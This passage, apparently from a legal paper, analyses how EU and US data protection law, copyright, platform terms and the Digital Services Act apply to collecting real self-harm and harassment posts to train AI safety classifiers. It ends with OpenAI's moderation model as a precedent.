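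Oddly, a company that collects the self-harm forum along with billions of other pages may benefit from *GC and Others*, while a team that carefully selects 10,000 posts from that forum cannot. One reason to treat them differently is that the company has to try to keep such posts out, while the team puts the most intimate ones into a single labelled file. But the company's filters must be able to recognise posts about health, and a developer who trains such a filter on real posts needs an Article 9 exception just as the team does.

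### Explicit consent

The simplest exception is explicit consent, which means an express statement, such as a signed form or a ticked box beside a sentence explaining what will happen to the post.

In its research draft, the EDPB says researchers can ask for explicit consent if no law authorises them to use sensitive data for their purpose. It accepts two flexible forms. People can give broad consent to an area of research before the exact projects are known, provided that the researchers follow ethical standards and add safeguards to make up for the vagueness. They can also give dynamic consent, in which the researchers ask them again as each project, or part of a project, takes shape. Dynamic consent would suit the forum because a member could agree to training now and refuse publication later.

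People can consent only for themselves, which is a drawback of relying on consent, as is the difficulty of reaching everyone. A woman who writes about her overdose may mention that her mother has depression. Her consent would not cover her mother's health data, so the team would have to remove that sentence or ask the mother as well. The target of a harassing post could consent to the use of what it reveals about her, but the team would first have to find her and show her the post.

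### What someone has manifestly made public

People who want to use public posts without asking for consent will probably rely on Article 9(2)(e), which lifts the prohibition for data that the person concerned has "manifestly made public". The EDPB accepts that researchers may sometimes use this exception and gives social media as an example.

In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court held that the person must have intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to open the data to the general public. Typing something into a website or clicking "Like" counts only if the user chose beforehand, for instance through settings they understood, to let an unlimited number of people see it. The EDPB's 2021 guidelines on the targeting of social media users list factors such as the default settings, whether the platform is meant for close contacts or a wide audience, whether readers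 need an account, and whether users learn that their posts are public.

On that test, the man who tweets #HappyBirthdayHitler from an open account has manifestly made his politics public. The woman on the self-harm forum is a harder case. Anyone can read her post without logging in, and if the forum told her this when she joined, the team can reasonably argue that she manifestly made her health information public. That argument is weak if the forum describes itself as a community of people who support each other and doesn't mention outside readers, because she may have been writing for its members. The team would need to check what the forum told its members at the time, which may be hard to establish for posts from ten years ago.

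Because she posts under a nickname, she has made public only that someone with that nickname harms herself, not that a particular teacher in Leeds does. If the team, or anyone it gives the posts to, can work out who she is, then the most damaging piece of information is one she never published. Traits that researchers infer, as Tan and colleagues did for distressed users, are also information that the person never published.

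The Court has also limited how far a public disclosure permits the use of other data. Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation in a public panel discussion. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court accepted that he might have made it manifestly public by doing so, but held that this did not allow Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation, gathered outside its platform, for personalised advertising. Although advertising is very different from safety research, the judgment suggests that a team which may use a woman's forum post should not assume it may also collect what she wrote about her health elsewhere.

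The exception covers only what people have made public about themselves, as the Court pointed out in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, so a man's post about his former partner's diagnosis does not bring it within the exception. She might have disclosed the diagnosis on her own page, but the team would have to check this for every target, and looking up thousands of harassed people to see what they say about their health or religion would itself be a serious intrusion. The mother with depression is in the same position as the target. Even if a team could rely on this exception for every author in its dataset, it would need another exception for the other people in the posts.

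### Research exceptions in national law

The research exception is the only one that could realistically cover everyone in the dataset. Article 9(2)(j) permits the use of sensitive data for scientific research, but only under an EU or national law that is proportionate and protects the people concerned, so whether the exception applies depends on the country. The EDPB says there is ample room and need for such laws, but does not discuss how existing ones apply.

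In Germany, the main provision is section 27 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which allows companies and federal bodies to process special category data for scientific research without consent. State universities generally follow their own states' data protection acts, which may differ.

Its project must first count as scientific research, which it probably does if it meets the EDPB's six factors. The research must also require these posts, and a trial with invented posts would help test that here too.

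Next, the institute's interest in using the posts must "substantially" outweigh the interest of the people in them. This is stricter than the balancing test for legitimate interest, because the team fails if the two interests are nearly equal. For the self-harm posts, the arguments that favoured training under independent review might well be enough, provided that nobody outside the institute sees the text. For the harassing posts, the institute could hardly show that its interest in using a woman's name substantially outweighs her interest, because the classifier does not need the name.

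The team must then protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, encryption and limits on access. It must anonymise the posts as soon as the research allows, and until then store separately any details that could link them to a person.

Section 27 lets researchers publish personal data only if the person has consented or if publication is indispensable for presenting findings about events of contemporary history. That exception might cover a historian who needs to print what a minister wrote, but the team can report how well a classifier works without printing a stranger's account of her overdose. It could therefore train the classifier and publish its error rates, but could release the posts only with consent or after genuinely anonymising them.

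So German law leads to nearly the same result as independent review did. But the exception covers only research. If the institute later wants to keep the posts to maintain a commercial moderation service, it needs a different exception.

A company that is not doing research has few exceptions to rely on. Those for substantial public interest and public health also require a law that authorises the processing. The exception for vital interests covers processing that may save a life, but only if the person concerned is physically or legally unable to consent. It suits a moderator who passes a suicidal message to an ambulance service, but would be hard to apply to the collection of 10,000 old posts.

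### Posts that may be crimes

Article 10 of the GDPR allows personal data about criminal convictions and offences to be processed only under the control of an official authority, or under an EU or national law with appropriate safeguards. Unlike Article 9, it has no exception for consent or for data that the person concerned has manifestly made public.

A post can be a crime in itself if it threatens to kill someone, incites hatred or, in Germany, insults someone. The GDPR does not define what counts as data about an offence, and it is an open question whether this includes a criminal post that nobody has prosecuted or even reported.

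There are good reasons to think that a file of threats with usernames attached counts as offence data under Article 10. The article mentions offences as well as convictions, so it does not depend on a verdict. In *GC and Others*, the Court held that it covers reports of an investigation or trial even if the offence is never proven. In a 2021 case about Latvian drivers' penalty points (C-439/19), the Court explained that the rule exists because such data can stigmatise people, which a file of threats linked to usernames could also do.

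However, in all of those cases an authority had accused or penalised someone. A raw post shows what a person did but not whether it was criminal, which may depend on context that no labeller has. If Article 10 covered any record of possibly criminal conduct, it would also cover a great deal of ordinary material, including a shop's camera footage of a theft and a newspaper's archive of readers' comments.

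The labels a team chooses may affect whether its dataset counts as offence data. Marking a post as "threat" describes the text, but marking it as "criminal defamation", the subject of a task in the 2026 GermEval competition, comes much closer to recording that its author committed an offence. If the author is identifiable, the second label is harder to defend, and a team that only wants to detect abuse can easily avoid it.

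National law does not always authorise research on offence data. Section 27 of the German act lifts only the Article 9 prohibition, so the Berlin institute would need separate authority for any posts that fall under Article 10. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 is clearer, because it treats data about alleged offences as offence data and permits its use for research in the public interest, with safeguards.

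If Article 10 does apply to criminal posts, it would protect a man who posts a threat publicly, because it takes no account of whether he published the data himself. A woman who describes her self-harm on an open forum, however, might lose the protection of Article 9 by posting there. The team can avoid most of this problem by separating threats from usernames as the posts come in, since it doesn't need to know who the harassers are.

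### The AI Act's exception for bias

EU lawmakers have already authorised one deliberate use of sensitive data in AI development. The AI Act of 2024 allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to use special category data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The package moves this permission to a new Article 4a and, in the Commission's version, extends it to other AI systems and models. The EU's data protection authorities asked for strict limits on the permission, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of IAPP slides. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the part of the package that amends the AI Act has been in force since July 2026.

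The permission applies only if the bias cannot be corrected with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. The provider must restrict access to the sensitive data, not share it with anyone else, and delete it once the bias is corrected.

Article 4a could help a team check whether its classifier treats people unequally. For example, a developer might need real posts by transgender people to stop Llama Guard from flagging sentences about transgender people too often. The article might also cover a self-harm classifier that misses distress among members of one ethnic group. It probably wouldn't cover a classifier that misses distress in everyone, because that classifier is inaccurate rather than biased. A regulator would be unlikely to let developers call every error a bias, since the exception would then have no limits.

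### The Digital Omnibus and the GDPR

The part of the package that would amend the GDPR is not yet law. EU member states agreed their position in the Council on 21 October 2026, and it differs from the Commission's proposal in several ways. The right-hand column follows Cornelißen's account of the Council text.

| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest | Article 88c: developers may rely on it for AI where appropriate, unless another law requires consent or people's rights override it | Article 88bis: developers may rely on it for AI without consent, and the balancing test remains |
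| Right to object | Unconditional | The existing right under Article 21, whatever the legal basis |
| Sensitive data | Article 9(2)(k): allowed in AI development if it remains despite measures to avoid it. The developer must remove what it finds or, if that takes disproportionate effort, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties | Allowed only if incidental and residual. The developer must delete what it finds or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties |
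| Pseudonymised data | A narrower definition of personal data | No change to the definition, but a new Article 25a says such data is not personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone |

In June, the country then chairing the Council's meetings proposed to drop the article on legitimate interest and mention the point only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) gives two reasons: the proposed safeguards largely repeated existing duties, and a special rule for AI could have undermined the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies and all legal grounds alike. Ireland restored the article after taking over the chair in July.

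Supporters say the changes will cut costs and make the law more predictable. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, quotes Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister for European affairs, as saying they would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Digital Regulation*, welcomed the Commission's proposals for clarifying hard-to-apply rules without fundamentally changing policy. The argument about predictability has some force, because AI developers already rely on legitimate interest and have had to defend it in disputes.

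The strongest criticism has come from noyb, the privacy organisation that Schrems chairs. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that AI companies' commercial interests would generally prevail over people's rights, even for people who were never their customers and for data entered decades ago. It adds that the Council's safeguards, such as the right to object, would apply anyway.

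The Council agreed with noyb on that last point, having also found in its June note that the proposed safeguards mostly repeated the law. noyb's broader claim that processing for AI would automatically be lawful is more doubtful. Cornelißen points out that the balancing test is part of the legal ground to which the new article refers, so developers would still have to carry it out. However, they and the regulators could take the test more or less seriously once the law names AI as a legitimate interest.

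Some governments share part of the criticism. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reports that Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data, and that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to a special rule for one technology. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position, but noyb describes the text as having German support. noyb's *KI* (2026) reports that the German government had asked in September for looser rules on AI than the Irish draft contained, so Germany's vote, whichever way it went, was not for stricter privacy.

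The European Parliament can begin negotiating with the Council only after it settles its position, which it expects to do in February 2027. Ströbele Romero reports that its two lead negotiators disagree sharply. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, said she would accept no compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, of the centre-right EPP, called for real deregulation. In early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments. Any of the provisions in the table could still change.

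### Sensitive data collected for safety

None of these reforms would let a team deliberately collect sensitive posts to train a safety classifier. A recital in the Council of the EU's June text, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), says the Article 9(2)(k) exception should not apply if a developer needs the sensitive data for the purpose of the processing. Under the recital, such a developer would have to use one of the existing exceptions or another EU law, such as the AI Act's bias rule. In October, the Council kept the exception limited to incidental data.

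The same recital would exclude sensitive data that people give an AI system while using it. A guard model that screens a chatbot processes health data whenever a user mentions self-harm, so the company that runs it would need a different exception for that processing as well.

The article on legitimate interest would help a safety team only with the ordinary test, and the team would still have to satisfy Article 9. Under a recital in the Commission's proposal, developers should consider whether their work benefits society, for instance by making outputs accurate and safe. A safety team could reasonably cite this recital when weighing its interests against those of the people in the posts. The package's common definition of scientific research could also make it easier for a company to show that its project qualifies, but the company would still need a national law like section 27.

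Lawmakers could close this gap by copying Article 4a. They could permit the use of real posts about self-harm, or of threats that reveal someone's religion, if synthetic text had proved inadequate and the developer kept the posts to itself and deleted them once the classifier worked. The team in the running example could then train its classifier anywhere in the EU, but it could not publish the dataset as planned.

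## Platform terms and copyright

A team that has satisfied the GDPR still needs permission from two other parties. The platform can set conditions on collecting posts from its site, and the person who wrote a post may own the copyright in it. Permission from one does not cover the other. Some Facebook users agreed to share the advertisements they saw with researchers at New York University, but Meta closed the researchers' accounts for breaking its terms. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025), a study of how data protection law, copyright and platform terms apply to AI research on Reddit posts, describes this case.

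### What people license when they post

X users keep ownership of their posts. X's terms say "What's yours is yours", which the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Dismissing Complaint* (2024) quotes in a case about scraping. In exchange for the service, users give X a free, worldwide, non-exclusive licence to copy, adapt and publish their posts and to pass those rights on. The licence now expressly covers training AI models, as The A.V. Club's *Twitter enshittifies away right to stop AI from scraping your stuff* reports. Reddit's licence does too, according to Dr_Jeff's *Your personal data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training* (2026), an entry on a site that annotates terms of service.

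The user grants the licence to the platform, so it gives a stranger who copies a post no rights unless the platform passes some of its own on. X does this through an agreement with developers who use its API, the official way for software to request posts. Reddit does it through deals with companies such as Google. A user who accepts such a licence lets the platform choose who else may use her posts.

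Because the licence is non-exclusive, the platform does not own the posts either. X cannot sue someone for infringing the copyright in a user's tweet, so it has to rely mainly on its terms.

### What X, Reddit and Wikipedia allow

The table draws on X's (2025) developer agreement, Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy*, and Wikipedia's terms of use and content licence.

| Subject | X | Reddit | Wikipedia |
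|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Banned without X's written permission | Banned without Reddit's permission | Allowed if it does not disrupt the site, which also offers bulk downloads |
| Training models | No training or fine-tuning of "a foundation or frontier model" | Needs written approval, even for non-commercial work | Allowed under the licence |
| Research | Through the API, for uses X has approved | Non-commercial, for approved researchers at accredited universities or in Reddit's own programme | Needs no separate permission to use the text |
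| Passing posts on | Banned unless X expressly permits it | Needs written approval | Allowed with credit and under the same licence |
| Removed posts | Reasonable efforts to delete, and within 24 hours of a written request from X or the user | Researchers must rerun their queries on the latest data, so that removed posts drop out | No duty on people who already hold copies |

None of the three platforms has an exception for safety work. Reddit comes closest by letting moderators use its data to build tools, but only for their own moderation. A moderator could build a filter for the forum she runs but could not pass the posts to a chatbot developer.

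X's ban on training is narrower than Reddit's. It covers training or fine-tuning a foundation or frontier model, but the agreement's list of definitions includes neither term, and it is unclear how much safety work the ban covers. A small classifier trained from scratch hardly counts as either kind of model. But developers often make guard models by fine-tuning a general-purpose language model, as Meta did with Llama Guard. A team would be wise to get X's answer in writing, especially since the agreement permits analysis only in ways X has explicitly approved.

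Reddit also forbids anyone from processing its data to infer sensitive characteristics of its users, such as their health or politics. This matters for the self-harm half of the running example, because a classifier that marks a post as describing self-harm arguably infers something about the writer's health. Guessing each author's age and marital status, as Tan and colleagues did with their forum posts, comes even closer to what the rule is meant to stop.

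The rules on removed posts give writers a practical way to take their words back, which copyright does not. Under X's current agreement, the person who wrote the asbestos tweet could demand that a developer who got it through the API delete it within a day. But he would have to know which developers had it, and someone who merely downloaded the GermEval files may never have accepted X's agreement.

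Reddit's experience with Pushshift, an archive that researchers and moderators used, shows how enforcement can backfire. According to Reagle's *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion*, one stated reason for cutting off Pushshift's access was that it kept deleted posts and was slow to act on removal requests. Large collections of Reddit posts now circulate as torrents, according to Oh and colleagues, and nobody can recall a post from a torrent.

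### Who is bound by the terms

A website's terms are a contract, so they bind only people who have agreed to them. Anyone who ticks a box while opening an account has agreed. For someone who only visits, US courts ask whether the site displayed its terms conspicuously and whether the visitor clearly signalled agreement, such as by pressing a button. A link at the bottom of the page is usually not enough. But a visitor who actually knows the terms and keeps using the site can be bound without clicking anything.

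The team could therefore read the self-harm forum without being bound by its terms, but would become bound if it studied them to see what they allow or registered an account to write to the moderators. Ethics committees recommend both steps, so a team that follows their advice is in this respect legally worse off than a careless scraper.

The leading cases concern companies that scraped far more than 20,000 posts, but they show which arguments a platform can use.

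**hiQ v LinkedIn.** hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that scraping public pages probably did not break the federal anti-hacking law. It warned that giving platforms "free rein" over public data they do not own risked creating information monopolies. However, a lower court found later that year that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and in December hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop scraping.

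**Meta v Bright Data.** Bright Data sells scraped data and scraping tools. In January 2024 a judge in California held that Meta's terms applied to people using Facebook and Instagram as account holders, and did not prohibit scraping public pages while logged out. Meta dropped the case the next month. The ruling depended on the wording of Meta's terms, so other platforms can avoid the same result by writing theirs more broadly.

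**X v Bright Data.** X's terms banned scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without its consent, and it sued Bright Data for doing so. In May 2024, Judge William Alsup accepted that Bright Data was bound by the terms because it knew of them, but he dismissed X's claims. X had not shown that the scraping harmed its servers, and California law does not allow a suit for a breach of contract that causes no damage. The copied posts belonged to X's users, and Alsup held that X could not use a standard contract to give itself a copyright owner's power to exclude others, because that would conflict with the Copyright Act. X could still seek permission to add evidence of harm to its servers.

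**Reddit v Anthropic.** Reddit accuses Anthropic of scraping posts to train its chatbot, Claude, and of misrepresenting what its bots were doing. Reddit sued in a California state court in June 2025 for breach of contract and four related wrongs. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. On 30 March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court, finding that each claim involved something beyond copying, such as breaking rules on access or interfering with Reddit's privacy promises to its users.

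The Anthropic ruling settles only which court hears the case, though some commentators treat it as a major win for platforms. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026) describes user agreements as an independent ground for liability. That may prove right, but the order does not decide it. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Thompson wrote as if Anthropic's breach were established, but was relying on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits.

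The two California judges also applied different tests. Thompson used the usual one, whether a contract claim contains an extra element that a copyright claim lacks. Alsup asked whether enforcing the contract would undermine copyright law. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) calls Alsup's approach arguably a significant departure from earlier cases, while *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, says he was finally asking the right question. Alsup's approach seems better for user posts, since a platform that disclaims ownership of them should not be able to decide who may copy them. But neither ruling binds the other judge, so a research team cannot count on a court following Alsup's.

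### What a breach costs

X has since tried to fill the gap that Alsup found. Its terms now set damages in advance at $15,000 for every million posts that someone accesses in breach of the terms within 24 hours, according to ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*, an automated summary of the version in force since 9 October 2026. The clause first appeared in November 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Says X's New Terms of Service Will Stifle Independent Research* (2024) links it to X's failed case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that scraped posts to research hate speech. A court dismissed that case partly because X could not identify the right kind of damage. X appealed, and the civil liberties groups ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute backed the researchers in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024).

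A team that wants 10,000 posts would be far below the million-post threshold. Even the 800,000 posts and comments from which the GermEval tweets were drawn would fall below it. For a small academic project, a more likely penalty is losing its accounts and API access, which a platform can revoke without going to court. That loss can end a study that needs fresh examples.

Getting past technical barriers is riskier, because US law separately forbids circumventing measures that control access to copyrighted works. Reddit has used this rule against the AI company Perplexity and against SerpApi, which it accuses of taking Reddit posts from Google's search results. Techdirt writers Masnick and Cushing object that Reddit doesn't hold the copyright in the posts and that SerpApi scraped Google, not Reddit. A Manhattan judge nevertheless let most of the case proceed in the summer of 2026, according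 to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Shortly before, a different judge had dismissed a similar suit by Google against SerpApi but allowed Google to refile. Until appeal courts settle the question, a safety team should not bypass a CAPTCHA or disguise its scraper to get posts.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets some researchers get data from a platform whether or not it wants to share it. The article applies only to platforms that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as X and Wikipedia. A typical self-harm forum would be far too small to qualify.

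Article 40 gives researchers two routes to platform data. For non-public data, a researcher applies to a national regulator, which vets the project and can require the platform to hand over the data. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. For public data, researchers can approach the platform directly, and those at non-profit bodies also qualify. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, including through terms that prohibited eligible researchers from scraping public posts.

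Both routes are limited to research on systemic risks in the EU. The DSA's list of these risks includes the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's physical or mental wellbeing, so harassment and self-harm both fit. Vetted researchers may also study whether a platform's measures against those risks work.

The DSA does not say whether researchers may train a classifier on the data. The answer should depend on what the classifier is for. If a university trains one to estimate how many threats women receive on X, the classifier is a measuring instrument, and this use seems to fall within the permitted purpose. A team that trains the same classifier to screen a company's chatbot is building a product to address a risk outside X.

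Even the university would have trouble sharing its work. X forbids people who get data this way to share it, "including any derivatives thereof", with anyone outside the approved application, except regulators or where the law requires disclosure. X could argue that a trained classifier is a derivative. That reading is hard to reconcile with the duty to publish results, but the university could satisfy that duty by publishing error rates and estimates without releasing the model. Article 40 is therefore useful for studying abuse on X but poorly suited to building a safety dataset for public release.

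### Which posts have copyright

Copyright protects only original expression. In EU law, a text must be its author's own intellectual creation, and the Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009) that even an eleven-word extract could qualify. US law requires a minimum of creativity, which names and short phrases do not meet.

Copyright therefore doesn't protect most short insults. Someone who writes "go and die" has made no creative choice that the law would recognise. The asbestos tweet is closer to the line because its author built it around a twist, but a court might well find it too short to show enough creativity. A woman's four-paragraph account of how she began to hurt herself is almost certainly protected, because she chose what to tell and in what order. It doesn't matter that she wrote it under a nickname or never thought of it as a literary work.

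A forum member owns the copyright in her posts, and when she dies it passes to her heirs, generally for 70 years. Data protection law largely stops protecting people when they die, so copyright may be the only remaining legal claim over posts by forum members who have since taken their own lives.

Copyright is a poor guide to who needs protection. A harasser owns the copyright in a long, original threat, but the woman he threatens has no rights in it unless he copied something she wrote or photographed. Copyright also doesn't depend on how sensitive a post is. A 500-word complaint about a football referee is protected, while a ten-word disclosure of an overdose may not be.

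In the EU a platform may also hold a separate database right if it has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting its collection. With this right, the platform can stop people from extracting a large part of the collection, or from repeatedly taking small parts in ways that conflict with the collection's normal use.

### Text and data mining in Europe

Training a classifier requires copying the posts. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive permits this through two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Whether training a chatbot fits that definition is disputed, but training a classifier to learn which phrases tend to occur in threats fits it much more clearly.

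Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research. They need lawful access, which includes access to pages anyone can read for free. They may keep the copies securely, for example to let others verify the results. Rightholders cannot opt out, and a contract term that forbids such mining is unenforceable. To qualify, a research organisation must either be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. It does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results.

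Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, for any purpose. They may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. Rightholders can opt out, but for online material they must use machine-readable means such as a robots.txt file.

The right to opt out a forum post belongs to the copyright owner, the person who wrote it, but only the site's operator can edit its robots.txt file. Reddit's file tells all crawlers to stay away, and Oh and colleagues treat it as a valid opt-out. That is clearly correct for any database right that Reddit holds. It is less obvious that a company with a non-exclusive licence can opt out on behalf of millions of users, or that its failure to opt out should count against users who would have done so.

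German courts have tested both exceptions in a case about LAION, a non-profit that built a free dataset of almost six billion links to images, with descriptions. LAION had downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from an agency's website to check that the description matched it. Kneschke sued for infringement. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception. The court held that building a dataset could count as research because it was a step towards later findings, even if companies could use the dataset too.

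The Hamburg appeal court upheld the result in December 2025 and allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. It thought LAION could also rely on the general exception. The agency's terms had banned automated downloading in ordinary English, but the court was not satisfied that software could have read the ban in 2021, when LAION made its copy. Owners who opt out in ordinary prose today may have a stronger case, because language models can now read it.

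These rulings help a team that builds an abuse dataset, since the exceptions apply to text as well as pictures. But the rulings concern the copying needed to make a dataset, not training a model. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics, and held that the mining exceptions did not cover those copies. That argument applies much less to a classifier that outputs only a score than to a model that can reproduce text.

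The UK exception, in section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, is narrower. It lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. As under Article 3, a contract cannot override this permission. The UK has no counterpart to Article 4, so a company training a commercial guard model on British forum posts generally needs a licence for any that are original enough for copyright.

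### Fair use in the United States

US law has no specific exception for text mining, so a developer relies on fair use. Courts decide fair use case by case, considering the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market. A developer may therefore not know whether the copying was lawful until someone sues.

In *Bartz v Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge Alsup, who had also decided *X v Bright Data*, held that training Claude on books was fair use because the training had such a different purpose from the books themselves. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But he held that downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not fair use, even if Anthropic might later train on some of them. Anthropic then settled, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Authors who opted out of the settlement were still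 suing the company in the summer of 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*.

Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for a developer, in *Kadrey v Meta*, but on much narrower grounds. The thirteen authors who sued lost because they produced no real evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. Chhabria thought that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, since a model can flood the market with competing works. He criticised Alsup for giving this danger too little weight.

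Both judges were considering models that generate text. In an earlier case, *Thomson Reuters v Ross* (February 2025), a court rejected the fair use defense of a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's summaries of court rulings. The company appealed. Ross's tool did not generate text, but it competed directly with the service whose material it had copied. The ruling therefore suggests that producing no text is not enough on its own to make an AI system's training fair use.

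A safety classifier has a stronger claim to fair use than any of these systems. It does not write forum posts, so it cannot replace them or dilute a market for them, and the woman who wrote about her self-harm was not selling her post. The strongest argument against fair use is that a market for training data now exists, since Reddit and X sell access to posts. But the money goes to the platforms, and the courts in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both rejected the argument that losing fees for training counts as market harm. Training a classifier on public posts is therefore probably fair use, though no appeal court has said so.

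Few forum members could take the question to court anyway, because an American author normally has to register a work with the Copyright Office before suing, and hardly anyone registers a forum post. Fair use is also a defence only to copyright claims, so it would not excuse the team for breaching a ban on scraping in terms it had agreed to.

### Publishing the posts

Publishing a dataset requires separate permission, because making a work available to the public is a different act from copying it for analysis, and Articles 3 and 4 cover only copying. The LAION case is not a precedent for publishing copied works, because LAION published only links to the pictures and descriptions of them.

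National law allows some limited sharing. Germany lets non-commercial researchers share their copies with a defined group for joint research and with individual outsiders who check the quality of the research, but they must end access once the work is done. The UK is stricter. A researcher who transfers a copy made under section 29A to anyone else infringes copyright unless the owner has agreed. In the United States, a court might accept publication for research as fair use, since the posts have little market value. The fair use argument is weaker for publication than for training, because readers of the dataset get the complete text.

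An open licence does not solve the problem, because nobody can license rights they do not own. Zhang and colleagues released *ALTO* under CC BY, which can cover the labels they added and their selection of items, but not a stranger's original post. For its Wikipedia dataset, Jigsaw correctly waived rights in the dataset itself and left the comments under Wikipedia's licence. That licence allows republication, so as far as copyright and platform terms are concerned, Wikipedia is the only one of the three platforms whose posts the team could publish openly without asking the platform or the writer.

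Oh and colleagues suggest publishing only the ID of each post. Others can then fetch the text from the platform under its rules, unless the author has deleted the post. This works well for copyright and deletion, though X's current agreement counts IDs as X content, so a team would need to check that X permits it to share them. But it is nearly the worst choice for privacy, because anyone can use an ID to look up the author, as *SCRum-9* acknowledges.

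### A university and a company on the same forum

Oh and colleagues use Reddit to show how much depends on who wants the data. Suppose a German university and a German start-up each want the same 10,000 public posts from a self-harm community on the site, and Reddit has approved neither project.

| Step | University | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping despite Reddit's terms | Article 3 applies, so Reddit's ban on mining is probably unenforceable | Bound by the terms if it has agreed to them |
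| Reddit's robots.txt file | Cannot override Article 3 | Probably works as an opt-out under Article 4 |
| Keeping copies | Allowed for research and for checking results | Only as long as mining requires, if Article 4 applies at all |
| Publishing the posts | Not covered | Not covered |
| Data protection | GDPR applies, usually with research in the public interest as the legal basis | GDPR applies, usually with legitimate interest as the legal basis |

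The university's advantage is large but ends at publication. Reddit may also take measures to protect its network, provided they go no further than necessary. Oh and colleagues think that a limit on the rate of requests might be proportionate, but that a blanket ban on automated access probably is not. That is a reasonable reading of the directive, but it gives a university little practical help if Reddit blocks its scraper, because the university would have to go to court to get access.

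Article 3 does not cancel Reddit's other rules. Reddit's bans on identifying users and inferring their health are not meant to stop text mining, so they still bind researchers who have accepted them. Utrecht University tells its researchers that copyright-based bans on scraping do not apply to them, but strongly advises them to follow a platform's other terms and cites the Zurich experiment as a warning.

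This arrangement is defensible as copyright policy because universities publish what they learn and companies often do not. It makes less sense as protection for the people who wrote the posts. The woman on the forum is no less exposed when a university copies her post, and she cannot opt out of Article 3 even if she owns the copyright. The law denies the start-up access, but the company could buy that access from Reddit, also without asking her.

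## Precedents from content moderation and crisis services

Companies that run a chatbot or a social network get text from their own users, so they don't have to scrape or buy posts. They have trained safety classifiers on this text for years, usually under a clause in a privacy policy. Charities and platforms have also analysed messages from people at risk of suicide, and two of the best-known projects ended within days of public criticism.

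### OpenAI's moderation model

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. OpenAI trained it partly on production traffic, the real requests that people sent to its models before ChatGPT came out.

They drew a large random sample of requests, masked anything that might identify a person, and ran the current version of the classifier over it. For people to label, they picked some requests at random, some that the classifier scored as probably harmful, and some with scores near the middle, where it was least certain. They retrained the classifier on the new labels and repeated the process.

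Only 0.04% of the sampled prompts involved self-harm. To collect 10,000 of them by random sampling, OpenAI would have had to go through 25 million prompts. Choosing prompts by score found up to 22 times more harmful examples, but software still had to search many harmless messages.

Models trained on public datasets did badly on requests from OpenAI's users. The requests were usually much longer than the Wikipedia and Twitter comments in those datasets, and once OpenAI had enough labelled examples, adding academic data could make the classifier worse. This adds to the doubt about whether forum posts suit a classifier meant for a chatbot, but only a company with a chatbot has the right kind of text. OpenAI did not publish its users' requests. Markov and colleagues instead released a dataset drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from text written by models.

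The purpose was partly commercial from the start. Markov and colleagues wanted to keep OpenAI's models from producing forbidden content, but they also mention customers who need to reduce "brand risk". A commercial purpose doesn't make the work illegitimate, since a filter can protect both a company's reputation and its users.

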